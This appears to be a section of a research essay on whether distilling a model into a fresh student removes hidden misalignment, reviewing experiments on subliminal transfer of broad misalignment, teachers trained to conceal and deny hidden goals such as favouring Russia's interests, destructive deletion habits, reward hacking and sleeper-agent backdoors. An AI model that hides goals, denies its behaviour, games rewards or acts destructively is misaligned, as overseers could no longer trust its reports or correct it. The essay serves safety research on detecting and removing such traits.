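The filter may itself have carried some information. It removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so which tasks remained depended on where the teacher had used destructive language. Checking plans one at a time can't detect that pattern. But the habit also passed between larger models, for which the filter kept most of the plans, so it can pass without heavy filtering.

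### Harmless examples that rebuild the teacher

These results are a case of subliminal learning, and they fit Greenblatt's concern about internal structure better. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much broad misalignment can pass in this way.

The teachers were Llama models fine-tuned on bad answers of one narrow kind, such as unsafe medical advice. They gave coherent but misaligned answers to 83.3% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Students that started from the original model then learned from these teachers on general prompts or mathematics problems. For general prompts, the researchers filtered out misaligned answers before training the students on the teachers' text. The table shows how often the students gave misaligned answers afterwards.

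| What the student learned from | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's full probabilities on those answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Its own answers, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Hiding the probabilities helped only a little here, though it almost completely blocked the backdoor in the tests by Mansurov and colleagues. Having the student write the answers didn't protect it either, because the teacher's scores still pushed it to answer like the teacher. In a related test, filtering the student's own answers made no difference.

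The choice of prompts mattered more, which supports part of Greenblatt's case. Students trained on 7,500 mathematics problems picked up far less misalignment than students trained on only 1,200 general prompts. Some of the remaining rise may come from the mathematics training itself, since De Muri and colleagues found that it made students less safe even when their teacher was clean. That effect can't explain the results on general prompts, because Askin and colleagues found that aligned teachers made misaligned students safer on the same prompts.

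They also tested whether a student picks up the trait from the text or from the teacher's probabilities. When the teacher was a model trained to give bad medical tutoring, its student gave misaligned answers 52.8% of the time if the teacher had also written the training answers, and 51.7% if a model trained to give bad sports summaries had written them. With the sports model as the teacher and the medical model as the writer, the rate was 12.8%. Checking which model wrote the text therefore offers little protection when a student learns from probabilities.

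More complicated behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) used 14 Llama models with 70 billion parameters, each of which had a hidden behaviour and had been further trained to deny it. One subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They distilled each model into a clean Llama model of the same size on ordinary Alpaca prompts. They then asked the teachers and students about themselves and told them to be honest about any special goal.

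The teachers described their hidden behaviour in 22% of answers, and the students did so in 65%. The student figure comes from the stage of each student's training when it described the behaviour most often, but giving the teachers a similar advantage would raise their figure only to about 26%. Students of a teacher without a hidden behaviour rarely described any of the 14 hidden behaviours. In a version of the experiment that trained students on written answers, removing every example that showed the behaviour didn't significantly change the result.

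These figures measure only whether the student can describe the behaviour, and a student that describes a preference for Russia's interests may not act on it. Even so, information about the hidden behaviour clearly passed through ordinary chat.

It passed much less easily to an unrelated student. Llama students with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same data, described the behaviour in 18% of answers, compared with 63% for a 70-billion-parameter student that shared the teacher's base model but had different later training. The small students' size may explain part of the gap, but a different starting point also tends to hinder subliminal learning. Hidden traits therefore probably survive most easily under Greenblatt's cheapest option, distilling a model back into its own base.

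Using an unrelated student doesn't fully solve the problem. In another experiment by Prasanna and colleagues, a preference for an animal passed from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student. Dang and colleagues also report that destructive habits passed from Llama to Qwen, but that evidence is weaker. Their Qwen students chose destruction 9 points more often than the original Qwen model, but in the same kind of test, a Llama teacher trained on random harmless tasks had raised its student's rate by 15 points.

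### Training that favours the goal

If training a capable model tends to produce hidden goals regardless of the data, distillation from a perfectly aligned teacher should produce them too. In a 2026 discussion on Redwood Research's blog, one participant called that outcome "pretty unlikely". The available experiments support that view, although they test much weaker models than the ones people worry about.

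Askin and colleagues distilled an aligned teacher into students they had already trained to misbehave. The rate of misaligned answers fell nearly to the original model's, even without filtering, whether the students learned from answers, probabilities or scores. Distillation restored alignment more completely than it had transferred misalignment. The researchers suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may explain this difference, in which case a base model without such training might not show it.

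The evidence from reinforcement learning is less clear. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models trained on tasks with exploitable rewards. Their behaviour was consistent with seeking apparent success, but also with a habit that spread only to tasks resembling the training tasks. Training GPT-4.1 to imitate reward hacks had a broader effect. The training method may therefore affect how widely a bad habit spreads, and relearning is a form of imitation.

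Stronger models may still develop hidden goals more readily. Greenblatt considers that case "basically hopeless" for distillation if the result is an agent that schemes consistently. Testing for this tendency would require a capable teacher known to be aligned, which developers don't know how to guarantee.

### A trigger, a habit or a goal

The case for relearning is clearest when a backdoor's planted trigger never occurs in the query set. Prasanna and colleagues distilled a model containing a replica of a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor without triggering it, and the backdoor didn't transfer to the student. Dang and colleagues trained teachers to act destructively only after a certain phrase, and the phrase changed the students' behaviour by no more than a point. However, those teachers had learned the condition imperfectly, and the French backdoor of Dubiński and colleagues shows that a student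 can sometimes learn a condition from unrelated data.

There is also reason to expect relearning to remove a habit that came from one part of training, because the developer can leave that part out. But the habit may show faintly in everything the model writes. Dang and colleagues' student models learned to delete things even though the plans they were trained on contained no deletions. Their general abilities hardly changed (they scored 65.7% on MMLU, compared with 68.4% for the original model), but their teachers had no extra abilities to pass on.

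Prasanna and colleagues tested whether a student model can gain an ability from its teacher without also picking up the teacher's habit. The teacher, a Qwen model, was better at mathematics than the Llama student and had a system prompt telling it to love owls, wolves or elephants. The query set mixed ordinary chat with olympiad problems, and the researchers removed every answer that mentioned the animal. Before distillation, the student solved 40% of the test problems and named the animal as its favourite about 1% of the time.

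| Training data | Names the animal | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 examples, used once | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 of the examples, used 16 times | 2% | about 77% |
| Student rewords the prompts | 22% | 78% |
| Student rewords the answers in pieces | 11% | 73% |
| Student rewords each answer whole | 5% | 53% |

Repeating a small set of examples almost removed the preference without reducing performance in mathematics. The researchers suspect that the student memorises particular wordings instead of picking up faint patterns across many answers. But an animal preference is a simple trait, and this one came from a prompt, so a habit built up over months of reinforcement learning may be harder to remove.

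The case for relearning is weakest when the model has a general goal. Deceptively aligned and backdoored models both behave well on nearly all inputs, but Prasanna and colleagues expect them to differ internally in an important way. A backdoor can stay inactive until the trigger appears, whereas a model looking for chances to pursue a goal has to keep track of that goal on ordinary inputs too. A student trained on the model's ordinary answers could then pick up the goal.

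They found some support for this. They used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The hidden behaviour appeared in that text more often for some of their 14 teachers than for others, and students of those teachers described it more often. For another set of teachers, trained by a different method to deny their behaviour, it appeared in only 5% to 6% of cases, and students described it in 7% of answers. Those teachers may also have passed on a stronger habit of denial, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

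Researchers deliberately trained the behaviour into all of these teachers, and nobody seems to have distilled a model whose harmful goal arose by accident. Prasanna and colleagues didn't use broadly misaligned teachers in their mathematics experiment because the ones they trained had become too weak at mathematics to teach it. It therefore remains untested whether a student can learn a valuable skill from a broadly misaligned model without becoming misaligned too.
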